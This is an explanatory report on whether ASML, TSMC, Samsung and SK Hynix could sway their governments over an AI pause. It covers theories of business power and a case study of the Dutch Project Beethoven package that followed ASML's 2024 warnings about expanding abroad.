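# How far TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and ASML can sway their governments on AI policy

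## Which firms and governments are involved, and what would an AI pause ask of them?

Most of the advanced chips used for AI depend on four companies. ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print circuit patterns on chips. TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) makes processors to other companies' designs. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, both South Korean, make much of the memory those processors use. Their governments treat them as national champions, which means seeing the companies' success as a national interest.

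An AI pause is an agreed or imposed halt to, or limit on, the development of more capable frontier AI (the most capable general models at a given time). Calls for one grew in the autumn of 2026. Some versions of a pause would not restrict the chip firms, while others could not work without the agreement of the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments. Each firm's influence over its own government therefore matters, and it depends first on what the firm makes and how much of the national economy relies on the firm.

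### One processor, four firms

Nvidia, an American company, designs the processors that the big AI developers use but does not make them. Dennis Cremers, who led a study of the industry at Statistics Netherlands, told DutchNews.nl (2026) that the newest AI chips come from American designers and East Asian factories that use Dutch machines.

ASML, a Dutch company, makes lithography machines, which project the pattern of a circuit onto a wafer, a silicon disc with a light-sensitive coating. The factory then etches the pattern into the material beneath and repeats the cycle for dozens of layers. Shorter wavelengths of light produce finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use wavelengths of 193 nanometres or more, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. An advanced processor needs EUV for its finest layers and DUV for many of the rest. Nikon and Canon of Japan also sell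 DUV machines. Only ASML sells EUV machines, and a competitor would have to reproduce its network of specialist suppliers as well as the machine. ASML (2026) reported selling only 67 new lithography systems of all types in the first quarter of the year. The company's shares trade in Amsterdam and New York, no single investor controls it, and the Dutch state owns none of it.

TSMC buys these machines and runs the factory. It is a foundry, a company that makes chips for others to sell. Chang and Huang (2026), in *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market*, put its share of 2025 foundry sales at 69.9%, using figures from the research firm TrendForce. Samsung came second with 7.2%. AI depends on TSMC even more heavily. "Every leading AI chip still runs through its factories," the market analyst Zavier Wong said in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit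 hit record in third quarter* (2026). Switching to a new supplier would take a customer up to a year of testing and approval, according to an official of Taiwan's economics ministry in 世界新聞網's *台外銷訂單連21紅 創雙新高* (2026). The official has an interest in saying so, but TSMC's spending plans also suggest that it would be hard to replace. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported a budget of US$60–64 billion for new plant and equipment in 2026 alone. Foreign investors own most of TSMC's shares, and Taiwan's government keeps a minority stake.

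To be useful, the processor has to fetch enormous amounts of data, and ordinary memory is too far away and too slow to supply it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this with stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. TSMC joins the two in a packaging step it calls CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). Only SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron supply HBM in quantity.

SK Hynix is smaller than Samsung in memory overall but leads in HBM. It began shipping the newest generation, HBM4, in larger volumes in the third quarter of 2026, according to Soha's *Không phải Mỹ hay Trung Quốc* (2026). The Chinese memory maker CXMT is advancing, and reports of its progress helped push Korean chip shares down in October, but it is not yet a substitute. International Business Times' *Korea's Top 10 Conglomerates Lose $830 Billion in a Month* reports that SK Hynix's largest shareholder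 is SK Square, the investment arm of SK Group. SK is a chaebol, a large family-controlled business group.

Samsung Electronics, the main company in the largest chaebol, makes phones and appliances, runs a foundry, and produces more memory than anyone else. International Business Times' *5 Top KOSPI Stocks Investors Are Watching Right Now in 2026* (2026) put its capacity for DRAM, the standard working memory of computers and the memory used to make HBM, at 650,000 to 700,000 wafers a month, the largest in the industry. TSMC could absorb some of Samsung's foundry customers, but other memory makers have little capacity to spare because chip demand already exceeds supply. The Lee family controls Samsung Electronics through holdings in other group firms, but ownership is widespread among South Koreans. The Korea Herald's *Who rules Kospi?* counted 4.61 million shareholders at the end of 2025,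 about one in eleven of the population.

### How much each firm weighs at home

Economists at the Dutch bank ING estimated in October 2026 that ASML directly made up 1.3% of the Dutch economy in 2025, up from 0.1% in 1995, and would reach 1.6% in 2026. Including ASML's Dutch suppliers and its investment raises the 2026 figure to 2.2%, according to IO+'s *ASML puts the Netherlands ahead in Europe's tech race, ING says* (2026).

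ING compared this with Nokia, the Finnish phone maker, whose share of Finland's economy fell from nearly 4% around 2000 to 0.5% by 2011. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ASML* (2026) puts the peak at 3.8% and mentions an OECD study that linked Nokia's decline to slower productivity growth across Finland. ING's economists do not think the Netherlands is as exposed. If anything, the comparison overstates ASML's relative weight, since the 2.2% includes suppliers and the Nokia figure covers Nokia alone. Without suppliers, ASML's share is 1.6%, against Nokia's 3.8%.

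ASML spent almost €3.4 billion on research and development in the Netherlands in 2025, according to IO+'s *ASML towers over Dutch R&D ranking as fewer firms invest* (2026). That was 17% of all Dutch private R&D and more than the next eleven companies spent together. At the end of March 2026, ASML made up 14.69% of the AEX, Amsterdam's main stock index, behind Shell, according to exchange data reported in *Largest companies in the Netherlands 2026* (2026). Its share would be larger if index rules did not cap each company's weight.

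Taiwan depends far more on TSMC. 施 (2025), *大到不能倒的台積電* ("TSMC, too big to fail"), a set of slides by a former vice-premier of Taiwan, gives the company's annual sales as NT$2.89 trillion and the island's GDP as NT$25.55 trillion. Sales were therefore equal to 11.3% of GDP, but that figure isn't comparable with ING's 1.3%, because GDP counts only value added, which is what a firm's output sells for minus what it paid other firms for materials and services. TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, so half of sales is probably a cautious, if rough, estimate of its value added. Even that would put the company above 5% of Taiwan's economy, a larger share than Nokia's at its height.

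TSMC's share of national corporate tax is closer to Nokia's. The same slides put TSMC's yearly tax at NT$233.4 billion and Taiwan's total corporate income tax at NT$1.08 trillion. That is about 22%, though the true share is somewhat lower because TSMC owes part of its tax abroad. Nokia sometimes paid as much as 23% of Finnish corporation tax in the decade to 2007, according to an Economist analysis in Business Insider Australia's *These 10 Companies Are Absolutely Enormous Compared To Their Headquarter Countries*. TSMC made up 45.05% of the Taiwanese stock market's total value in February 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC accounts for over 10% of Taiex turnover Tuesday* (2026).

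Taiwan's export statistics sort goods by type, not by maker. Integrated circuits, which include TSMC's chips and those of smaller rivals, accounted for US$26.30 billion, or 35%, of Taiwan's US$75.30 billion in exports in July 2026. With other components, computers and network equipment included, the share was 78.5%, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI boosts Taiwan's July exports; electronics component sales hit high* (2026). *國內生產與所得*, from Taiwan's central bank (中央銀行), attributes 6.66 percentage points of the economy's 8.68% growth in 2025 to net exports.

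South Korea's trade figures likewise cover the whole chip industry, which Samsung and SK Hynix dominate. Semiconductors made up 43% of exports in the first ten months of 2026, according to trade ministry figures in WAM's *S. Korea's exports top US$1 tln for 1st time* (2026). In November the share reached 51.8%, or US$62.98 billion, up from about 28% a year earlier, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*. Part of the jump reflects much higher memory prices, but the ministry's data do not separate price from volume. Exports, like TSMC's sales, are also gross figures, so they overstate the industry's contribution to national income.

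The stock market is a less steady measure of the industry's weight. Samsung and SK Hynix made up about 40% of the Kospi, South Korea's main share index, in mid-2024 and a record 60% two years later, according to Hindustan Times' *Korea's Chips Rally Is Driving Its Stock Market Into a Danger Zone*. Then investors lost faith in the returns on AI spending. *AI trust crisis exposes cracks in Korea's stock market* (Choi, 2026) reports that by 20 November the Kospi had fallen about 47% from its June peak, against 18% for the American Nasdaq, and that the two firms' share of the index had slipped to nearly half. Exports broke their record in the same month. A South Korean government considering a pause would therefore face an industry with extraordinary sales and millions of shareholders who had just lost heavily.

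Of the four firms, ASML matters least to its home country on nearly every measure, even though it is the hardest to replace. A government may care more about how much its own country depends on a firm than about how much the world does.

### Three designs for a pause

In a voluntary slowdown, developers such as OpenAI or Anthropic choose to train new models later or more slowly. This does not bind chip suppliers or require Taipei, Seoul or The Hague to pass a law or sign anything. Chip firms would see the effect in their orders, and Wong, the analyst, expected chipmakers to "feel it quickly" if AI laboratories slowed their development of new models. The size of the effect is hard to predict, because developers would still need processors to run their existing models. Contracts would also limit the effect, at least for a time. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in April that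 long-term agreements with their own customers were supporting the chipmakers' expansion plans. The home governments would mostly have a budget problem. Taiwan's statistics office already lists tighter American AI regulation among the uncertainties in its 2027 growth forecast, as news.at's *Taiwans Wirtschaft wächst durch KI-Boom um über 13 Prozent* reported. But these governments would have little to bargain with, since the slowdown would not need their consent.

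States could instead cap or halt large training runs through a law or treaty limiting the computation used to train a single model, measured in arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, which brings extra duties but not a ban. The limit would bind developers and data centre owners, most of them American or Chinese. Chip suppliers would be involved in enforcement. The same processor can train a model one day and run one for customers the next, so inspectors would want to know where the large clusters are and what they are being used for. TSMC and the memory makers might have to report shipments and help designers like Nvidia build in hardware that reveals a chip's location or logs its use. Their governments would have to write the reporting rules, share customs records and perhaps admit foreign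 inspectors to factories. These measures would add administrative work and intrude on trade secrets, but chip sales could continue.

Limits on the making or sale of AI chips would hit the four firms directly. One option is a quota on ASML's new EUV machines. This would take effect slowly, because chipmakers could keep using the machines they already have unless ASML also stopped servicing them. Service and upgrades brought in €2.5 billion of ASML's €8.8 billion in sales in the first quarter of 2026. A limit further down the chain would work faster. At TSMC, CoWoS packaging looks like a better target than the production lines, because AI processors are a main use of CoWoS, while the production lines also make phone chips for Apple. For SK Hynix and Samsung, the obvious target is HBM. They could switch some of that capacity back to ordinary memory and sell it at whatever the market price was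 by then.

Unlike the other two designs, such a limit would require each home government to license or ration the output of its most valuable company, enforce the rule, and accept the lost tax revenue and growth. Each would also want the others bound, because if Taipei rationed processors and Seoul did not, Samsung's foundry would be the first to gain. Export controls, which forbid or license sales abroad, are a partial precedent. US-led restrictions already keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China. But those controls close only one market, while a pause on chips would shrink the whole market.

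### What counts as leverage

Leverage here means a firm's ability to get a policy that its government would not otherwise have chosen, so a policy that suits a firm does not prove that the firm has leverage.

A small case from Taiwan shows how hard it is to tell a company's influence from an interest it shares with its government. In April 2026 the financial regulator raised the limit on how much of its assets a domestic equity fund may put into a single large company from 10% to 25%. Only TSMC was big enough to qualify, and JPMorgan thought the change might draw in more than US$6 billion, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC’s relentless rise powers Taiwan’s market value above India’s* (2026). The regulator had a plain reason to act without prompting, even if the change looks like a favour to TSMC. A fund with a 10% limit cannot keep pace with an index in which one company makes up over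 42%. Without evidence that TSMC pressed for the change, or that the regulator had meant to leave the limit alone, the case shows only a shared interest.

The firm does not have to ask, though. A minister who drops a plan for fear that a company will build its next factory abroad has yielded to leverage, even if the company never contacted the government. Theories of business power address how this works. The test is whether the government acted differently than it would have if it had nothing to hope for or fear from the firm.

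The same test applies to a pause. Suppose Seoul refused to sign a limit on HBM. Chips make up half of exports, so ministers might well refuse anyway to protect jobs and revenue, and Samsung and SK Hynix would get what they wanted without influencing the decision. The refusal would suggest company influence if ministers had leaned towards signing, for the sake of safety or relations with Washington, and then changed course after the companies objected.

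## How does a company gain leverage over its own government?

Governments can forbid a company to do many things, but they can seldom order it to invest. In a market economy, managers decide where the next factory goes, and voters judge ministers partly by the jobs and growth that follow. The political scientist Charles Lindblom built a theory of business power on this in *Politics and Markets* (1977). A recession can bring down a government, so every government tries to keep companies investing by offering inducements such as tax breaks, roads and trained workers.

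A company has structural power when its government depends on its investment, jobs and exports. This dependence gives the company influence even when it asks for nothing. Lindblom called the result the "privileged position" of business. An official who grants it "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured to do so", as Blokland quotes him in *Politics is no Match for Business*, an essay on Lindblom's book. The official only has to see that the economy will not run unless companies cooperate.

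Lindblom returned to the idea in 1982 in "The Market as Prison". Farrelly (2007) explains in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* that many reforms bring their own punishment, because companies respond to higher costs by cutting jobs or investment, and the economy slows. No one has to organise this. A government that considers doubling the minimum wage can foresee the job losses and drop the plan before any company complains. Farrelly adds that the market represses change without stopping it completely.

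The theory is better at explaining why business in general does well than why one company wins a particular dispute. Most firms are too small for a government to worry about their leaving, but TSMC is an exception because it is so important to Taiwan's economy. Structural power also changes over time. Lindblom thought in 1977 that governments had been slowly gaining authority over business for decades, and Blokland argues that deregulation and privatisation then reversed the trend.

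Blokland's main example is the car factory that Tesla opened near Berlin in 2022. Tesla promised 12,000 jobs at first, in Brandenburg, a state of about 2.5 million people. The authorities had to clear 300 hectares of forest and move a railway station two kilometres for the factory, and state ministers met Elon Musk in person. But environmental checks and residents' appeals delayed the final permit, and the factory opened about eight months after production should have started.

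Lobbying power comes from what a company does, such as meeting officials, funding trade associations or offering expert advice. Lindblom thought companies had an advantage here too, because they have money, a professional organisation and easy access to officials who already deal with them. Once a company starts lobbying, it tends to continue. Drutman (2012), in *The Business Of America is Lobbying*, argued that American firms open Washington offices for many reasons, but that having an office leads them to value lobbying more and pursue their aims more actively. A company's lobbying budget may therefore grow as much from habit as from success.

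### What a threat to leave is worth

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of how leaving and complaining interact. A customer unhappy with a product, or a member unhappy with an organisation, can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Complaints carry more weight if the person complaining could plausibly leave. But if leaving is too easy, the people most likely to demand improvements leave first, and nobody remains to press for them. Loyalty delays exit and gives complaints time to work.

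A company faces the same choice in its home country. It can lobby, which is voice, or move abroad, which is exit. Threatening to leave combines the two, but the threat is useful only until the company leaves, because it then has little left to bargain with.

Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* turns Hirschman's argument into a game. Exit is costly, but an organisation's leaders can prevent it by choosing a suitable policy. Voice is also costly, and it gives the members a share of what the two sides together save by avoiding exit.

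Suppose a company would gain €2 billion by moving abroad, after all its costs, and the state would lose €10 billion. The company will stay for any payment above €2 billion, and the state is better off making any payment below €10 billion, so any amount in between leaves both better off than if the company moved. If they split the €8 billion surplus evenly, the company gets €6 billion (2 + 4). Instead of money, the state could offer a railway line, a looser rule or a refusal to sign a treaty.

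In this example, structural power sets the range of possible payments, since the 10 measures how much the country depends on the company. Lobbying power helps determine where in that range the payment falls. The company might get little more than 2 if it negotiates badly and close to 10 if it negotiates well.

Now suppose that moving would cost the company 3. It would stay without being paid, so a government that knew this would ignore its threat to leave and pay nothing. But the company knows its own costs far better than officials do. Let *q* be the probability officials assign to the company gaining 2 by leaving. Refusing to pay carries an expected loss of 10*q*, while paying costs about 2, so officials should pay if *q* is above 20%.

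If the state stood to lose 50 instead of 10, it should pay whenever *q* was above 4%. A government that depends heavily on a company may therefore pay to prevent a departure it thinks very unlikely, so a payment doesn't prove that the company would have left.

Governments also have to consider whether paying one company will lead to more demands. If two others then demanded the same amount, paying all three would cost 6, and officials should refuse unless they thought *q* was above 60%. A state with one dominant company has less reason to worry about other companies following suit than a state with twenty large ones, though the dominant company can ask again.

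### Factories, suppliers and staff

The two firms below would benefit equally from being abroad, through lower taxes or cheaper land. But one would gain 2 overall by leaving and the other would lose 3, largely because it has more at home that it would need to replace.

| | Shallow roots | Deep roots |
|---|---:|---:|
| Benefit of operating abroad | 7 | 7 |
| Cost of replacing a factory it cannot resell | −2 | −4 |
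| Cost of finding new suppliers | −2 | −3 |
| Cost of replacing skilled staff who stay | −1 | −3 |
| **Net gain from leaving** | **2** | **−3** |

A company is less likely to carry out a threat to move abroad if it can't recover the cost of its factories by selling them. It can keep using them at home, but moving means paying for new ones. Its reliance on local suppliers and engineers also makes moving harder. But the threat is riskier for the government to ignore, because if the company left, the suppliers would lose their main customer and some of the engineers would lose their jobs.

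New factories are different because the company hasn't sunk any money in them yet. Suppose building the next plant abroad would gain the company 2 and cost its home state 4. The company's threat to build abroad is believable because it would gain from doing so, but the state should pay at most 4 to keep the plant. ASML's dispute with the Dutch government was about this kind of expansion.

Once a company has built a plant, the advantage shifts to the government, which can raise taxes or tighten rules knowing that the plant can't move. Scholars of multinational companies call this the obsolescing bargain. It applies only partly to chipmakers, because they have to keep buying new equipment to stay competitive. TSMC spends so heavily on plants and equipment that every few years it chooses again where to build, even if it never closes a factory in Taiwan.

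### Dependence runs both ways

A company can also defy its government without moving any of its operations. Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke (2014) studied how Britain and the United States rescued their banks in 2008. Both governments wanted the strong banks to take public money alongside the weak ones. In Britain, HSBC refused, and the industry-wide plan failed. HSBC earned most of its revenue outside Britain, which limited how British regulators could punish it for refusing. The large American banks earned much more of their income at home and did not dare defy their regulators, so American taxpayers shared in some of the healthy banks' later gains.

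The comparison is useful because the two governments wanted similar things at about the same time. The banks' size can't explain the difference, since the American banks were also enormous. But the negotiations took place in an emergency, and in a longer dispute a government has time to find other ways to press a company like HSBC.

Like HSBC, the four chip companies get most of their revenue from abroad. But HSBC earned its money in foreign branches, while the chip companies make much of their output in plants at home that need local permits, electricity and export licences. How much a home government could take away is therefore a better measure of a company's independence than its foreign revenue.

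Woll (2016) also studied the bank rescues and found that differences in lobbying could not explain why the terms varied between countries. Banks did best where they failed to organise a collective response and left the government to stabilise the economy. Woll concluded that structural power is strongest when the industry as a whole does nothing. This fits HSBC's refusal to join a common plan. Counting meetings with ministers would not detect this kind of power.

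### When voters are not watching

Companies get more of what they want when voters pay no attention. Culpepper argued this in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), using evidence from France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands on the rules for hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. These rules affect workers and investors a great deal, but few voters follow them, so parties and parliaments mostly stay away and organised managers shape the rules.

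"Business power goes down as political salience goes up," according to a summary quoted in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*. Culpepper's book defines salience as an issue's importance to the average voter relative to other political issues (quoted in *Quiet politics*, 2011). When salience is low, managers can rely on skilled lobbyists and on legislators and journalists deferring to their expertise. Culpepper considered these advantages more important than campaign donations. The book contrasts low-salience issues with executive pay, which makes voters angry.

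Evidence from the United States fits this pattern. The political scientist Mark Smith examined more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the biggest spenders on lobbying, had taken a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side, according to American Affairs. Voters often notice the issues that unite businesses, which gives politicians an electoral reason to resist.

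Smith's result also suggests that attention hurts a company only if the public disagrees with it. A national champion may have the public on its side, and might then want more publicity. For example, Samsung's millions of shareholders would hear about a plan to limit memory production, and many would oppose it.

A government can weaken the companies' advantage by hiring its own experts. After the financial crisis, British regulators tightened capital requirements that the banks had long opposed. Public anger helped, as did the Bank of England's ability to judge the banks' warnings for itself. Few ministries can judge companies' claims about advanced lithography in the same way. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) looked back over a decade of change and found quiet influence "alive and well" despite a noisier political climate.

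### Support with conditions

States sometimes help companies without giving in to them. The sociologist Peter Evans explained how in *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), a comparison of the computer industries in South Korea, Brazil and India. A state has embedded autonomy if its civil servants have close ties to industry but are independent enough to refuse what companies ask for. Officials without those ties know too little to help an industry grow, and officials who have the ties but lack independence may end up serving the companies.

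South Korea's government of the 1960s and 1970s is the best-known example of such discipline. It controlled the banks and gave cheap loans to companies that met export targets, while those that failed could lose their credit. The companies received enormous help, but on the government's terms. The conditions attached to a subsidy, and whether the state enforces them, are therefore better evidence of leverage than the subsidy's size.

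In the bargaining example, close ties help officials estimate *q*, the chance that a threat is real, and independence lets them act on the estimate. But Evans saw that success could undermine the arrangement. As companies grow, they can borrow elsewhere (Samsung no longer needs a state bank to finance a factory) and form alliances with foreign firms, so the government's threat to withdraw support loses its force.

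### How to test for influence

The simplest test of leverage compares what a company asked for with what it got. Smith's study did this on a large scale. But a company may ask for twice what it wants, so that getting half is a complete success, or ask only for things it expects to get. The government may also have wanted the same thing already. Brandenburg moved a railway station for Tesla, but it had its own reasons to outbid the other German states that wanted the factory.

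Disputes between government and company avoid that last problem, because shared interest is a poor explanation when ministers publicly opposed a measure and then adopted it under pressure. But disputes are a biased sample. A company that usually gets its way quietly will appear in the record only when it had to fight, often with the public against it, so a researcher who studied only disputes could conclude that a powerful company was weak. Ministers can also stage resistance to make a concession they had already planned look hard-won.

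A researcher can go further and ask what would have happened without the company's intervention. One way is to compare two countries that faced the same choice with different companies, as Culpepper and Reinke did. But no two countries are alike, and with only four chip companies, one unusual case can change the result. Another way is to compare drafts of a law from before and after the company intervened, though officials may have changed their minds for unrelated reasons. They may also have changed their minds because the company gave them accurate information, which is still influence but doesn't require a threat.

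All of these tests struggle to detect influence when officials know that a company would object and so never write the proposal down, leaving no demand, dispute or draft to compare. Interviews can help, but a retired minister may be reluctant to admit having feared a company, or may exaggerate the fear to excuse a bad decision.

Treating every silence as proof of hidden power would be just as bad, because no evidence could count against that claim. A better test is whether ministers' behaviour changes as their country becomes more dependent on a company. For example, ASML's share of the Dutch economy is far larger than it was in 1995. If structural power matters, Dutch ministers should have become more careful about ASML's wishes since then, even on questions where the company stayed silent. Such a change still wouldn't be conclusive, since a growing company also gives voters more reason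 to want it protected.

### Four predictions

The theories lead to predictions that the record of the four chip companies can support or contradict.

*Mobility.* If mobility gives a company leverage, it should win more when it can put its next investment elsewhere than when it threatens to move existing plants. The government should grant concessions before the company commits to a site, and they should be worth less than the state would lose if the company went abroad. A large concession to a company that officials knew could not leave would be evidence against this explanation, unless the officials were acting on an interest they shared with the company.

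*Public attention.* Companies should get their way more often on technical matters, such as how quickly they can write off new equipment against tax, than on issues voters follow, unless the public sides with them. Voters followed South Korea's dispute over working hours for chip engineers, so the companies should have found it hard to win. An AI pause might start as one kind of issue and become the other. A treaty would make headlines, but officials would settle the definitions and exemptions later, when few people were watching.

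A company is likely to get less from its government where unions, residents or other industries want something different and are organised enough to say so. These opponents give ministers a political reason to refuse and a second source of information about whether the company's threats are real. They may be weak in a country where a single industry provides most of the growth. This prediction is wrong if the companies win as often against organised opposition as without it.

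*Foreign pressure.* A home government will probably side against its own company if defying a foreign power would harm the country more than losing the company's goodwill. Even a completely believable threat to leave should fail if defying Washington would do more harm than the company's departure. Moving may not help the company either if American rules still apply to it because of the technology it uses. It would do better to ask for a delay, an exemption or compensation, since its government can grant some of these without refusing the American demand. But foreign pressure can also strengthen a company at home. If the United States offers subsidies for new factories, the company's threat to build abroad becomes more believable, and the home government may have to match the offer.

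## What did ASML win from the Dutch state by warning that it might expand abroad?

On 28 March 2024 the Dutch cabinet announced Project Beethoven, a €2.51 billion plan to improve training, transport and housing for the chip industry. Most of the money was for the area around Eindhoven, next to ASML's home town of Veldhoven. Nine weeks earlier, ASML's chief executive had warned publicly that the company could expand elsewhere. The plan contained no grant to ASML, but it paid for much of what the company had said it lacked.

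### The warnings of early 2024

The dispute began with decisions that had little to do with ASML. In October 2023 the lower house of parliament voted to shrink the "30% ruling", which lets employers pay skilled migrants up to 30% of their salary tax-free. It also voted to abolish a tax exemption for listed companies that buy back their own shares. Meanwhile, the government was preparing a bill to control the number of foreign students, partly by limiting teaching in English. In November, Geert Wilders' anti-immigration party won the most seats in the general election.

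ASML recruits many of its engineers abroad, so all this made hiring harder to plan. The company was also running out of room in Brainport, the region around Eindhoven, which has 21 municipalities and just over 800,000 people. Companies there were short of staff, space and electricity.

On 24 January 2024 the business newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad ran a headline quoting Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, as saying that the company could expand "here, but also somewhere else". In February the paper reported that NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, was looking abroad too, and that a quarter of large companies were thinking of leaving or moving some activities. By mid-March, MPs from four parties had asked the cabinet to act.

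The Dutch cabinet came close to saying on record that ASML's warning had moved it. In its letter to parliament, *Innovatiebeleid* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, 2024), the cabinet named ASML as a recent sign that investment plans were under pressure and cited the January article in a footnote. It also warned that losing the investment would do great damage to the Dutch economy.

The cabinet made the stakes look large by opening its economic case with the 784,000 jobs in the whole high-tech sector, a tenth of Dutch employment. Its own estimate for the chip industry was about 53,000 jobs.

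### Where the €2.5 billion went

The cabinet signed a covenant with the province of North Brabant and the Brainport Foundation, which represents the region's municipalities, companies and universities. The covenant divided the costs between the state and the region (Rijk en regio, 2024).

| Purpose, up to 2030 (€ million) | State | Region and companies | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training staff for the chip industry | 450 | 225 | 675 |
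| Technology lessons in schools | 352 | 0 | 352 |
| Roads, public transport and cycling | 718 | 340 | 1,058 |
| Housing | 212.5 | 212.5 | 425 |
| **Total** | **1,732.5** | **777.5** | **2,510** |

Transport took the largest share. About €157 million went to a fast bus line from Eindhoven's main station towards De Run, the business park where ASML has its headquarters, and to housing along the route. Another €503 million was for the motorway around Eindhoven, a second bus line and better access to the north-west of the region. The north-west includes the Brainport Industries Campus, where ASML later chose to build. In March 2024, though, the state only reserved the €503 million and started a planning study.

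The housing money was meant to speed up the building of 17,000 homes and 2,280 student units. The 17,000 homes were on top of 45,130 that the state and region had already agreed. The subsidy averaged €10,000 a home and €33,000 a student unit.

For most measures, the cabinet published only a total up to 2030, but it gave a yearly budget for training. That budget rose from €31 million in 2025 to €108.5 million in 2030. From 2031 the state would pay €80.5 million a year, nearly all of it to teach and support the extra students.

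The cabinet paid for most of Beethoven with money it had already set aside for investment, so the cost fell mainly on other projects that might have received it. The €352 million for school lessons came from a separate programme, Techkwadraat, which had applied in the normal way to the National Growth Fund, a fund for projects meant to raise the country's future income. Another €1.28 billion came from the same fund, which the government had put on hold earlier that month, as Computable reported.

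### What the state asked for in return

The cabinet also wrote to ASML directly. Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Investeringen in ondernemingsklimaat microchipsector* (2024) expressed the "hope and expectation" that ASML would make its expansion investments in the Netherlands and keep its legal, tax and actual headquarters there. The letter set no job target, deadline or penalty. ASML did not sign the covenant, which neither side could have enforced in court.

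Zeedijk, an MP from the centrist party Nieuw Sociaal Contract, challenged this in April, asking in a written parliamentary question why ASML, NXP and Philips had not signed the covenant. Adriaansens, the economics minister, answered that the covenant only settled which public authority would do what, and that the Brainport Foundation already represented the companies (Zeedijk and Adriaansens, 2024, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*).

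The MP also asked whether such a profitable industry should have to contribute significantly, partly because other industries might later ask for the same treatment. Adriaansens agreed that the industry had an obvious interest and said that later agreements would reflect it. But the covenant did not set an amount for companies to pay. In a €1.6 billion deal for the region in 2022, companies had paid a third of the regional share. Under the same rule, they would have paid about €184 million of the new transport and housing money.

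Some private money followed. By February 2025 the regions had promises of more than €300 million for training, well above the minimum of €225 million. Regional authorities could supply part of that, so the companies' share is unclear. In November 2024 the Eindhoven region also began asking companies to pay into a fund for transport, housing and talent. Brainport Eindhoven's *Prospectus Brainport Partnerfonds* (2024) told them that the expected growth would happen only if the region could keep up with it.

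Another complaint was that a package to train engineers would take some of its money from teaching and research. Half of the yearly cost from 2031 would fall on the education ministry, which planned to cover part of it by cutting funding for vocational schools, universities and the national research council. The economics ministry planned to take its half from a scheme that supports joint research by companies and public institutes. Adriaansens named these sources of money but did not defend the trade-off.

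Brainport, Delft, Twente and Groningen together submitted training plans costing €1.6 billion, but the state had only €450 million. Parliament had asked for a balanced distribution, and the cabinet said in an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that it had achieved one by following the chip industry's stated staffing needs. Brainport's share was €275 million. The industry had influenced both the decision to spend the money and where it went.

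The Dutch cabinet only hoped that ASML would expand at home, a far weaker condition than the export targets South Korea set in the 1960s. Its failure to get a firmer commitment suggests that it felt it had little power to insist. But the risk was smaller than with a cash subsidy, because the Netherlands would still have had the homes, bus lines and engineers if ASML had gone abroad.

### Tax and migration

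ASML did better on tax than the March announcement suggested. Journalists had expected the package to reverse the cuts to the 30% ruling, but NL Times' *Over €2.5 billion confirmed for Eindhoven area, technical education* noted that it did not. The cabinet promised only a letter on other ways to raise the money.

A new coalition took office in July 2024. By the following February it had reversed the abolition of the share buyback exemption and most of the cut to the 30% ruling. The economics minister reported both reversals in Postma and Beljaarts (2025), in *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, and said the reason was to give businesses predictable policy. Under the tax plan that parliament passed in December 2024, the maximum tax-free share of a migrant's salary falls to 27% from 2027. The earlier plan would have cut it to 10% in the last part of the migrant's five years.

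That coalition, in which Wilders' party was the largest, had promised to reduce migration, but it still restored most of a tax break for migrants because employers wanted it. That looks like structural power, but ASML was only the best known of many companies that wanted the same thing. Every company that hires specialists from abroad benefits from the 30% ruling, and the buyback exemption helps any listed company with cash to return to its shareholders.

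The government conceded less on foreign students and still sent the bill to parliament in May 2024. The chip industry did get a route to an exemption, as universities could ask permission to teach technical degrees in English where the economy needed the graduates and the region was short of staff. The cabinet also wanted more foreign students to stay and work in the Netherlands after graduating, though it could not oblige them to.

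The two outcomes fit the theory that companies win more easily when voters aren't paying attention. Few people follow the rules on share buybacks, but the number of foreign students had become part of the election debate about migration and housing. The 30% ruling fits the theory less well, because it also concerned migrants and the companies still largely won.

### Power lines and permits

The electricity grid around Eindhoven was so full that new users had to wait for a connection. Provincie Noord-Brabant's *Convenant Rijk en regio investeringen in ondernemingsklimaat microchipsector* (2024), a briefing for the provincial assembly, said that the funding was already there and that the problem was urgency and priority. The province wanted a high-voltage station at Wijchen earlier than the planned 2029 to 2031, since it would free capacity for Brainport. It also wanted a new station at Eindhoven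 before 2032.

In the covenant, the state and the region agreed to look for a temporary solution, such as local generation or batteries, if the crowded grid blocked an important ASML investment. No other company got a similar clause. But they could not move ASML to the front of the queue for grid connections, because only the competition regulator can set the order. The regulator's new rules of April 2024 gave priority to users such as hospitals, schools and the police, and had no separate category for companies.

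By February 2025 the government had added the Wijchen project to its national list of priority energy works. The minister was confident that ASML would get enough power in time. The schedule is tight because the first part of ASML's new campus should open in 2029, the earliest year originally planned for the station.

Nitrogen was a harder problem to solve. Dutch law protects nature reserves from nitrogen pollution, and building work and traffic add to it. A ruling by the Council of State, the highest administrative court, had recently made permits harder to get for industry, housing and farming. The government's dependence on ASML had no effect on the court. The minister told parliament that he was worried but could not say what the cabinet would do about the problem.

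The package also left public services underfunded. The region expected to need about €150 million more for school buildings alone, but the covenant provided only for a study of the problem. Training plans came closer to meeting the industry's needs. In early 2025, the four regions expected to train about 33,000 extra technical staff by 2030, out of the roughly 38,000 needed.

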